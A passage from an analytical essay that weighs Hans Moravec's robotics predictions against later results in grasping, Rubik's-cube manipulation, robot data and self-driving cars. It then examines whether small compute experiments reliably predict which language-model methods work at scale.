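The fairest test is a robot that had the required computing power. In 2003 Moravec co-founded a company, Seegrid, which had sold its first dozen robots by late 2007. They pulled loads around warehouses and factories, using processors of about 5,000 MIPS, five times the requirement given in the 1994 talk. Once someone had led the robot along a route, it could repeat the journey by comparing its camera images with a three-dimensional map. This was a real advance on following buried wires. But the robot still fell short of the predicted first generation, which was supposed to be able to cook, because it could not yet find a load and pick it up.

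Moravec's predictions about simple household robots were more accurate. In *Robots Rising*, a frontwheeldrive interview about his 1999 book, he said that specialised robots should be crawling around many homes by 2008. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, was already attracting customers in 2003. It moved at random and sensed only the obstacles next to it, so it succeeded without the mapping that Moravec wanted to put into vacuum cleaners.

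In an August 2025 editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg wrote that general-purpose robots "don't exist yet" (Goldberg, 2025). The first generation was by then at least fifteen years behind the 1994 schedule.

### 800,000 grasps

When Moravec was working on his robot cart in the 1970s, the computing took hours and the driving very little time. Faster computers removed that delay, and the robot's own movements then took up most of the time. If an arm needs ten seconds to reach into a bin and close its fingers, a faster processor does not shorten that. At that rate, one robot needs 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to make 800,000 grasps. Ten robots could finish in just over nine days, but they cost ten times as much, and the price of robot arms does not halve every year or two.

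At Google, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment of this size for *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*. They recorded more than 800,000 grasps over two months, using 6 to 14 robot arms at a time. The team of four, which included Alex Krizhevsky, who had built AlexNet, trained a convolutional network to estimate the chance of a successful grasp from a camera image and a proposed gripper movement. The robot evaluated 64 possible movements, picked the best six, generated 64 more like them, and did this three times before it moved. It repeated the process two to five times a second, so it could correct itself when an object slipped.

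The arms began with random movements, which succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. The researchers retrained the network four times as grasps accumulated. By the end, about 70% of attempts succeeded, even though the robots still made one decision in ten at random to gain varied experience.

Picking things out of a bin is an unusually convenient task for such an experiment. The robot could check its own success. It first checked whether its fingers had closed completely, then compared pictures taken before and after it dropped whatever it held. Dropping the object put it back in the bin for the next attempt, and the bins had sloping sides so that nothing got stuck in a corner. People only had to switch the system on and change the objects now and then. A robot learning to crack eggs would need someone to supply a new egg and clean up after every attempt.

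Even so, ten seconds per grasp is optimistic. With six to fourteen arms over two months, each grasp took between 39 and 91 seconds of robot time, including any idle time. The grippers also wore down unevenly, and by the end the fingers of different robots had visibly different shapes. Levine and colleagues saw a benefit in this, since a network trained on worn and mismatched grippers learned to tolerate the differences.

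To test how much the amount of data mattered, they retrained the network on smaller portions of the data and tested it on objects that weren't in the training data. The table shows its failure rate over the first 30 grasps, averaged across four runs.

| Share of the grasps used in training | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| about 12% | 47.5% |
| about 25% | 36.7% |
| about 50% | 25.0% |
| all | 17.5% |

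A grasping program designed by hand failed 50.8% of the time. Another program, which used the same network and data but chose its grasp once and did not watch the result, failed 33.7% of the time.

Each doubling of the data cut failures by between 23% and 32%. If every further doubling cut them by 30%, reaching a 1% failure rate would take eight more doublings, or about 200 million grasps. At ten seconds per grasp, one arm would need 65 years. The estimate is rough, because the later grasps were better as well as more numerous, but it shows how slowly a robot becomes reliable when it has to gather experience in real time.

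Once Levine and colleagues had recorded the grasps, a faster computer would have let them train more networks on the same data. But the recordings covered only grasps from above, on flat surfaces. The researchers warned that the method was unlikely to work well on shelves, or on a robot that differed substantially from theirs. A researcher who wants to test a new kind of hand may therefore have to repeat the two months of data collection, which a faster computer does little to shorten.

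### Practising in simulation

Moravec anticipated this difficulty. He expected teaching second-generation robots to be very tedious, and in the 1994 talk the third generation avoids this by practising in "fast simulation rather than slow and dangerous physicality". If a simulated arm behaves like a real one, trials are again mostly computation. A thousand simulated arms moving at normal speed would make 800,000 ten-second grasps in less than two and a quarter hours, and cheaper processors would make it affordable to simulate more arms.

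The best-known attempt is OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), which trained a network to manipulate the cube with a single five-fingered hand. An existing program chose which faces to turn, so the network only had to control the fingers. The network learned by reinforcement, gaining points for bringing the cube closer to the next position and losing points for dropping it. Training ran for several months on 64 GPUs and 920 computers with 32 processor cores each, for a total of about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

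No simulator reproduces a real hand exactly, so the researchers trained the network in many slightly different simulations. They began with one version of the hand and cube. Whenever the network performed well at the edge of the current range of conditions, the training program widened the range, with more or less friction, stronger or weaker gravity, or longer motor delays. The network had a memory, and it seems to have learned to infer each simulation's physics from the cube's behaviour. The researchers hoped that it would treat the real hand as one more variation.

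They then tested each network on the real hand, giving it ten attempts at a sequence of 43 steps. Each step was a turn of one face or a flip of the whole cube, and the full sequence is as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. In the first three rows of the table, sensors inside the cube measured the positions of its faces.

| Training | Average steps completed | Reached the halfway point | Finished |
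|---|---|---|---|
| Variations chosen by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Variations widened automatically, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Variations widened automatically, several months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same network, but cameras judged the faces | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

This is good evidence that more computing can improve a robot's physical skill. The network in the third row had never practised on a real cube, and it did about seven times as well as the one trained for two weeks on a quarter of the usual number of machines. Some of the gain came from improvements the researchers made to the simulator and the network during those months.

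But the project still depended on physical work. The tendons that move the hand's fingers kept wearing out, so the researchers had to redesign parts of the hand. Better tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long. The researchers started each test with a solved cube and had the robot scramble it, because having a person scramble it correctly before every attempt would have taken labour and invited mistakes. Tests on the robot were expensive, so they ran only ten per network, compared with 500 in simulation for an easier task. With so few tests, a network that finishes two attempts out of ten could have a true success rate of anything from about 3% to 56%.

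Results in simulation also predicted results on the robot poorly. In the easier task, the hand had to turn a plain block to one requested position after another, up to 50 times. A network trained with variations chosen by hand averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The best network trained with automatic variations averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand. From the simulated scores alone, the two would have seemed about equally good. The vision network, when trained without variations, also did much worse outside simulation, misjudging the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulated pictures and by 129 degrees in real ones.

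Goldberg explains that handling objects is hard to simulate because the points where the gripper touches the object keep changing, materials bend slightly, and friction depends on microscopic features of each surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. A walking robot also depends on contact, but mostly at its feet, and it can often recover from a small slip at the next step. Simulators that run thousands of copies of a robot at once on one GPU have since made this kind of training much cheaper. The experimentation reply is therefore strongest for walking robots, because cheaper computing lets them practise more.

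Moravec thought that building good simulators would take human work as well as faster computers. In the 1991 essay he wrote that it would require "a large community of patient researchers", since a robot entering a kitchen would need to know what cupboards usually contain and how hard to turn a tap. By 2003 he expected it to take thousands of programmers, along with robots that went out to gather experience. Someone has to measure how slippery a wet plate is before a computer can simulate washing it. OpenAI's method partly avoids such measurements by using more computing to train across a wide range of possible values. This makes training longer, and in the block experiments, networks trained on a wide range from the start learned much more slowly.

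### The shortage of robot data

Goldberg's editorial compares the training data available for robots and language models. By the usual conversions, a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text and view the images used to train a large model. Robots need video paired with a record of the commands sent to each motor, which is scarcer. People can produce this data by teleoperation, repeatedly steering a robot through a task such as folding a towel. But the largest such dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of experience. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT will be ready in 100,000 years.

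He meant the figure as a provocation, and it assumes that nobody will buy more robots. If developers collect one year of experience in the first year and double the yearly amount from then on, they pass a total of 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. They could also spend more. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours, which would cost around $18 billion at $20 an hour for the person steering, plus the robots. A few of the largest technology companies could afford that. A robot may also need fewer years of experience than a language model needs of text, particularly if it starts from a model that has already learned about the world from text and pictures.

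The comparison is still useful because it shows that the shortage has little to do with processors. Halving the price of a chip would barely change the cost of those 877 million hours. Goldberg was still making this argument in January 2026, in an interview called *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

In 1998, Moravec told Hanson that ordinary computers could rely on people for the hard parts of a problem, such as getting data from the physical world, whereas robots had to handle those parts themselves. He therefore hoped that robots would drive AI forward. Instead, the developers of language models relied on text that people had already written, and their programs learned to converse and reason long before robots learned to cook.

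In the same exchange, Moravec granted that larger AI systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. He expected a commercial robot industry to pay for it, and Goldberg proposes much the same thing. In Goldberg's plan, companies first build robots for narrow jobs, using conventional engineering where learning is not yet reliable. The robots collect data while they do commercial work, and their makers use the data to improve them and add related skills.

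One of his examples is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. In four years its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels, over a hundred times as many objects as Google's arms picked up, and customers paid for the work. The machines recorded 22 years of robot experience, or about seven seconds per parcel. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person then helps. If "a few" means three, they drop about one parcel in 170. That rate is excellent by the standards of 2016, but far short of the six months without trouble that Moravec's customers demanded in the 1990s.

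Other developers want to skip the narrow jobs. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA believe that large-scale training like that behind chatbots will, within a few years, produce humanoid robots that can perform surgery or serve in people's homes. Tesla has workers wear cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up, and Figure, another humanoid maker, also plans to teach its robots from videos of people. Google's results partly support this approach, since failures kept falling as the data grew. But those data recorded what the robot did and whether it succeeded. A video of a person's hands contains no motor commands, and Goldberg thinks that nobody can yet recover precise three-dimensional movements from it.

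In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks makes the more fundamental objection that these videos leave out force and touch. Brooks led a group at MIT that built humanoid robots in the 1990s, and his present company sells warehouse robots on wheels that compete with the humanoids he criticises. He points out that most robots still use a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s, because nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry. People who steer robots by remote control feel almost nothing of what the robot touches, and the resulting precision is one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold towels but hardly enough to button a shirt.

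If touch is necessary, a larger computer will not help a robot learn from recordings that lack touch data. But OpenAI's hand is partial evidence that touch is less necessary than Brooks supposes. Its network received the positions of the fingertips and the cube, but no touch readings, and could still turn the cube's faces. It is unknown how much better it would have done with touch sensors. Brooks has predicted that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

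Brooks's history of grippers also supports Moravec on one point: a lack of computing power once limited even the design of robot hands. In the 2010s, Brooks's earlier company put a camera inside a gripper so that the robot could watch what it was reaching for. He writes that in the 1970s no reasonably priced product could have included enough computing to do that.

### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car is a robot designed mostly to avoid touching things, so its engineers don't face the problems of handling objects, such as friction and finger control. They also had a convincing demonstration early, in 1995, when Navlab V crossed the United States and needed a person for less than 5% of the journey. Even so, more than twenty years passed before companies could remove the driver and sell rides to the public.

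Part of that delay was due to hardware, since a 25 MIPS laptop could follow a road but could not have recognised cyclists and traffic cones. Another part came from the way engineers make a machine reliable. As Moravec described in the 1999 article, they fix the most frequent failures, which reveals rarer ones, and then fix those. A failure that happens once in a thousand hours takes, on average, about a thousand hours of running the machine to see, and after it is fixed, the next may take ten thousand. Each improvement makes the next trial longer, and a faster processor does not make rare events happen more often on the road. Simulation helps with the situations engineers have thought of.

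Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, has made more progress with driverless cars than anyone else in the United States, and its cars give hundreds of thousands of rides a week. According to the company's published safety analyses, which cover more than 100 million driverless miles, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. One car averaging 30 miles an hour would need about 380 years of continuous driving to cover that distance.

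Unusual situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars ran into gates and chains, and again after they drove past school buses stopped for children.

Driving is therefore a qualified success. Waymo's cars also ask remote staff for help when they meet something unfamiliar. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, considers the rate of these interventions the most important measure of a self-driving service, because it will determine whether the service makes money. According to Goldberg, Waymo combines learned programs with conventional engineering and keeps improving them with data from its fleet. This fits Moravec's expectation that commercial robots would pay for their own development, but it fits the experimentation reply less well, since the fleet had to gather much of its experience by driving in real time.

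### Was the hardware late?

Moravec's supporters have another explanation for the slow progress of robots. He may have underestimated how much computing power robots need. If so, inadequate hardware has held robotics back, and the lag between hardware and software is short.

In 2004 Moravec recalled raising his estimate for the brain from 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the late 1990s. He had a reason for the last increase that was unrelated to disappointing robots. Neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, so he had begun to scale up from the retina by volume instead of by the number of neurons. That can justify part of the rise in the first generation's requirement between 1994 and 1999, but not the further rise from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS by 2008, since his estimate for the brain did not change in those years. The requirement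 rose as computers passed the earlier figures and the robots failed to appear.

Anders Sandberg, who commented on Moravec's 1998 article alongside Hanson, suspected that even 10^14 operations per second might be 10 to 100 times too low. One of his arguments seems to support a lower estimate instead, because he thought the brain had only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, whereas Moravec had multiplied by about 100,000. In his better argument, he counted about 10^14 connections between small groups of cells in the cortex, each carrying perhaps 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, a computer would need 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that the number of signals is a poor measure of how much useful computation they accomplish.

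Suppose Sandberg was right and all of Moravec's figures were too low by a factor of 100. The first generation of 1994 would then need 100,000 MIPS instead of 1,000, which would have cost about $90 at Grace's estimated prices for 2015. Even the requirement of 2008, multiplied by 100, would have cost about $1,800, a small part of the price of an industrial robot. Late hardware can explain why robots disappointed people in 2005, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of a general-purpose robot in 2025, unless the true requirement was thousands of times higher than Moravec thought.

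The later generations are also evidence against it. Based on the same prices, the computing for a third-generation robot cost about $900 in 2015, five years ahead of the 1994 schedule. Computing for the fourth generation fell to roughly $300 between 2023 and 2026. The hardware for robots that were supposed to reason like people therefore arrived early, while engineers were still struggling to give robots the skills of a reptile.

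Supporters of the late-hardware explanation can make a stronger case by counting the computing used in training. Moravec thought that first-generation robots would get their basic skills from learning programs on supercomputers of about 100,000 MIPS. OpenAI used far more to train its robot hand. If each of its 29,440 processor cores was only as fast as the 5,000 MIPS processors in Seegrid's first robots, together they supplied about 147 million MIPS, not counting the GPUs. That exceeds Moravec's estimate for a whole human brain, and after several months of training at that scale, the hand finished the cube in two attempts out of ten. If teaching a robot one skill takes that much computing, nobody could have afforded to teach it hundreds of skills before the 2020s, and robotics is only a few years behind its hardware.

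This version is plausible for walking, where researchers can train robots almost entirely in simulation. For hands, it holds only if more simulated practice would have closed the gap between 20% and reliability, but simulated scores had already proved a bad guide to how the real hand performed. Moravec said in Scientific American that he would be proved wrong by a skill that robots could not acquire even with enough computing power to match a whole brain. Dexterity is now the leading candidate, but it does not yet refute him, because robots have acquired some of it and are still improving, and because his claim was about what computers can eventually do.

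The two explanations lead to different predictions for the next few years. If robots are held back by a lack of computing power, their hands should improve as developers train larger models on the recordings and simulators they already have. If Goldberg is right, improvement will depend mostly on how many robots are out working and recording what happens, so the price of robot arms will be a better predictor of progress than the price of chips.

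## Whether small experiments show what works at large scale

Cheaper chips should help developers of language models more than most researchers, because nearly all of each trial is computation. But the argument that cheap computing speeds up discovery by allowing more experiments also depends on whether the trials researchers can afford show what works at full scale. They may not, even when a trial is entirely computation.

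Suppose a laboratory has 10^21 FLOP to spend on experiments and can settle a question with a trial of 10^20 FLOP. It can run ten trials. If its compute grows tenfold and trials stay the same size, it can run a hundred. But if a method's advantage appears only near the scale of the largest models, and those models have also grown tenfold, each decisive trial must be ten times larger and the laboratory can still run only ten.

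| Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Trials if their size stays fixed | Trials if their size grows as the square root of compute | Trials if their size grows as fast as compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10^22 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 10^23 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 10^24 | 10,000 | 316 | 10 |

If the size of a decisive trial is proportional to C^k, where C is the laboratory's compute, the number of trials it can run is proportional to C^(1−k). The last three columns show k = 0, k = 1/2 and k = 1. When k is 1, decisive trials become more expensive even as hardware improves. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year, while performance per dollar has grown by only 49% a year, so a trial that must use a fixed share of the largest run's compute would cost about 3.4 times as much each year as the year before. Moravec's argument holds only if k is well below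 1.

### Steeper curves

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares two training methods with a function f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). An improvement is scale-dependent if f grows with C. If f is 2 at every scale, a small test correctly shows how much compute the new method would save on a large model. But f might be 2 for small models and 1,000 for large ones, an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), and a small test would then badly understate the savings.

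The usual measure of a language model's error is its loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next piece of text better. Some of the loss never goes away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest tends to fall as a power of compute. If it is A·C^(−a) for the old method and B·C^(−b) for the new one, setting the two equal gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b).

When a and b are equal, f is constant. When b is larger, the new method's curve is steeper and f keeps growing. The curves then cross at some point, below which the new method is worse.

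Gundlach and colleagues measured these curves for LSTM networks and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights. The measurements took three days on eight GPUs. They found an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The table shows the reducible part of the loss according to their fitted curves.

| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
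| 10^16 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 10^19 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10^22 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

With these exponents, f nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

The curves for transformers and LSTMs cross at around 10^13 FLOP. This is a rough extrapolation, because the researchers fitted the curves only to results from 10^16 FLOP upwards. But it is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used in the first LSTM experiments in 1997. Someone who thought of the transformer that year might have tested it, found it no better than an LSTM, and dropped it. By 2017 an ordinary GPU was fast enough to show the transformer's advantage.

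Most of the other changes that developers made to language models seem to help about equally at every scale. The researchers replaced the modern parts of a transformer with 3.6 million weights with older ones, one at a time. The model needed 17% more compute with an older type of unit, 44% more with an older way of encoding word order, and 87% more when the step that keeps signals in a steady range was moved back to its old position. Different schedules for shrinking the weight adjustments during training made a difference of less than 5%. When the researchers put back four old parts at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T.

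They then extended the curves to the compute levels of 2023. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributed one of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, which they used because the factors multiply, these two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of the progress they could account for. For someone training with only 10^16 FLOP, all the better methods together might have made training 20 times as efficient.

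These totals are much less certain than the curves. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the factor of 3,360 could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even with the measured results at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. Epoch AI called it heroic to extrapolate over five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for changes in the exponents, using published results from many models, and reported that they were negligible. Researchers have spent years learning to scale up transformers but have hardly tried with LSTMs, so a well-tuned large LSTM might do better than the curve predicts.

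However, Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's steeper curve with eight GPUs, by training models of several sizes and comparing the slopes. This partly undermines their warning that scale-dependent improvements may look modest in small tests, and so be hard to identify without a great deal of compute. Such an improvement can be easy to recognise in small experiments, provided that its curve crosses the old one at a low level of compute.

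### Designs that change places

The harder case for Moravec is a design that beats others in small trials but loses to them in large ones, or the reverse. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues looked for such reversals in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). They trained more than 100 models, covering ten designs and between 15 million and 40 billion weights, and concluded that the best design could differ from one scale to the next.

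One example is the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search produced. The table compares its scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with those of an ordinary transformer of similar size.

| Weights in the ordinary transformer | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| 60 million | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| 223 million | 74.0 | 70.5 |
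| 738 million | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| 2.9 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 |

A researcher who stopped at 60 million weights would have chosen the wrong design, the Evolved Transformer. But its early lead was small, and at the second size it had 79 million weights to the ordinary transformer's 60 million. The ordinary transformer was already ahead at that size on two other sets of tests. Careful small trials might therefore have raised doubts, and a trial with about 220 million weights would have been enough to show which design was better, without the 2.9-billion-weight version.

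Tay and colleagues also found that the Performer, a design meant to process long texts with less computation, improved much less with size than the ordinary transformer. Going from 220 million to 740 million weights cut its error by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the transformer. A small experiment would not have misled anyone about which design was better, because the Performer was worse even at 16 million weights.

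Rankings can also reverse over a much smaller range of model sizes. Developers who run out of text sometimes train on the same text repeatedly, and must decide how many times. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), 36 repetitions worked better than 24 for a model with 35 million weights, but clearly worse for one with 80 million, just over twice the size. A larger model can memorise more of its training text, so it probably gains less from repetition.

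### Sorting advances by the compute they need

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted seven advances into two classes. Compute-independent advances bring similar gains at low and high compute, while compute-dependent advances bring large gains at high compute but little or none at low compute. The researchers estimated most gains from published papers, then tested five of the advances on models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. A gain of 2 means the model reached the same loss with half the compute.

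| Advance | Class | Gain estimated from papers | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts (only part of the network works on each word) | dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (each word draws on only some earlier words) | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
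| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model writes) | dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization (keeps signals in a steady range) | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (same arithmetic, less moving of data) | independent | 1, but 2–4 times faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Sparse attention and multi-query attention harmed the smaller model and barely harmed the larger one. The researchers expected this trend, but the test stopped before either method became useful. The results are also slightly inconsistent: for the larger model, the paper lists a lower loss with each method than for the unmodified network, which should have made their gains greater than 1.

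Together, the three supposedly independent advances gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. If that decline continued at larger sizes, small trials would be misleading in the opposite direction, by making minor improvements look important. Two sizes are too few to tell whether it would, especially as every model trained for 50,000 steps and the full-sized version needs about 600,000 to finish learning.

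Henry Josephson, one of the team, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), an article for Epoch AI's newsletter. He wrote that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent advances accounted for perhaps 99% of the total gain. The percentage depends on how the gains are measured. On the logarithmic scale that Gundlach and colleagues used, the low ends of the team's own estimates give about 86%, close to the 88% that Gundlach's group reached by a different method.

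The claim about development is more doubtful. Sanderson and colleagues say that their classes describe where an advance brings its main benefits, and that researchers may first find a compute-dependent advance in smaller experiments. Measuring how much compute discovery takes requires adding up the compute used in the experiments.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to discover 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute of every model trained for the paper that introduced it. The transformer, the most valuable of the compute-dependent advances, took little compute to discover. All the experiments in the original paper came to 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which an H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2023, could perform in about eleven hours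 at full speed.

Other innovations took much more compute. Experiments on DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts used 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and those on training a model to predict several words at once used 3.9 × 10^23, more than GPT-3's entire training. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount. Most of these nine reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so nobody has to train a model to see whether it learns as well, although testing some of them takes thousands of chips for a short time. Researchers with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could have developed half of the innovations.

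The compute behind each innovation, excluding the negligible cases, grew by a factor of 2.53 a year. If laboratories' compute grew fivefold a year, as the compute used for the leading language models did, then k is roughly log 2.53 / log 5, or 0.58. Barnett's range of uncertainty for the growth rate puts k between 0.39 and 0.76. At 0.58, a laboratory with ten times as much compute can run 2.6 times as many trials of the kind that led to a published innovation, so cheap compute helps, but far less than it would if trials had stayed the same size.

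However, Barnett's figures measure the computing power researchers used, which may be more than they needed. As chips got cheaper, people may have run larger experiments simply because they could, in which case the true k is lower. On the other hand, Barnett counted only what successful papers reported, which leaves out failed attempts and most later work that checked whether an innovation still helped in a much larger model. If those checks have grown faster than the original experiments, the true k is higher.

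Josephson's article also answers an objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who studies how fast AI might improve itself. Davidson argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few laboratories can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enormous by the standards of a few years ago. This reply is reasonable, but it abandons the extreme case because it implies that decisive trials grow over time while remaining much smaller than the largest runs. That agrees with a k between 0 and 1.

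### Predicting large runs from small ones

Developers try to avoid large trials by fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. In the most common version,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and E is the loss that no model can remove. Training takes about 6ND FLOP. A developer trains many small models, finds the values of the constants that fit best, and calculates what a large model would do.

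The first well-known scaling law for language models led developers to train early large models on too little data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a larger model and little for more data. In 2022, a DeepMind team working on a model called Chinchilla found that size and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a developer who followed Kaplan's rule would need 3.7 times as much compute as one who followed Chinchilla's. By their formula, this rises to about 11 times at the scale of GPT-3.

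The correction took a lot of computing power. Barnett estimates that the Chinchilla experiments used 10^23 FLOP, a third of what it took to train GPT-3. Later researchers traced most of the disagreement to details that matter mainly in small models, such as which weights to count and how to choose the training settings, so better small experiments could probably have led to the right rule with less computing power.

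Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this idea more generally in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. The results depended above all on how thoroughly they searched for good settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the scaling law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

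Small models are harder to tune. In a random search, 7.9% of the combinations of settings brought a model with 4 million weights close to its best performance, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find a good combination 73% of the time with the larger model but only 28% of the time with the smaller one, which would need sixteen tries to reach 73%. A researcher who tries only a few settings on small models may mistake a lucky choice of settings for a better method. This could explain some of the reversals that Tay and colleagues reported, since they used one training procedure for all ten designs.

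If data grows in proportion to size, training a model with 268 million weights takes about 4,500 times as much compute as training one with 4 million, so a search of 256 runs at the smaller size uses about 6% of the compute of a single run at the larger size. Lourie and colleagues used their method to test whether the normalization step in a transformer should come before or after the main calculation, a question that had taken the field years to settle. They found that putting it first works better as models grow, as developers of large models had learned from experience.

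They were more cautious about predicting the exact loss of a much larger model, because small errors in the fit compound. The experimentation reply seldom depends on such predictions, because a researcher choosing between two methods only has to know which will work better.

After finding good settings for a small model, a developer still needs settings for the large one. One technique rescales certain quantities inside the network as it grows, so that the best settings stay the same. Another fits a curve through the best settings at several small sizes. Lourie and colleagues think both work reasonably well because slightly wrong settings do little harm in large models.

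Several recent studies have compared rankings from small and large models. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 ways of preparing training text, first with a model of 125 million weights and then with a billion-weight model tuned separately for each dataset. When the small model was trained at an ordinary learning rate, the two rankings disagreed badly. In one comparison, raising that rate slightly changed which dataset gave the better small model. Cutting the rate by a factor of at least 30 made the small model worse, but it raised the correlation between the two rankings above 0.95, where 1 would mean identical order. At such a low learning rate, the result depends mostly on how closely the training text resembles the test text, and much less on quirks of the particular training run.

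A small model can be informative about large ones even when it seems to have learned nothing. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), small models did no better than guessing on two multiple-choice tests, yet their predictions still correlated closely with those of large models. Experimenting on small models could also save a lot of compute. The smallest models in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) use about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the billion-weight models whose ranking they are meant to predict.

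Another test concerned reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to right answers. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared five combinations of settings on models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, using grade-school mathematics problems. The ranking was the same for both models, except that two adjacent combinations swapped places. Five combinations is a small sample, though a random ordering would match that closely only about 4% of the time. There was also a systematic failure, in which high learning rates that looked promising in the small model could make the large one overfit.

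Results for optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights, are less encouraging. According to *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), a newer family of optimizers looks best in small models, but its advantage shrinks as models grow from 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion weights, and rankings also change with the length of training. A short trial can therefore be misleading even when it uses a full-size model.

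The gains from better data may also depend on scale. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the standard methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warned that at larger scales the gain from data might shrink and the gain from methods might grow. Small models benefit from carefully filtered text because they can absorb so little, but large models may do better with more text of lower quality. Many improvements in method mainly keep very large training runs from breaking down, and small runs cannot test this benefit.

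The evidence favours a qualified version of Moravec's premise. Small trials often rank methods correctly, but only if researchers run many of them at several sizes and know which settings distort the comparison. Nearly all of these tests stop at a few billion weights, well below the largest models, so they show only that small trials can predict the results of medium-sized ones.

### Ideas that small trials would reject

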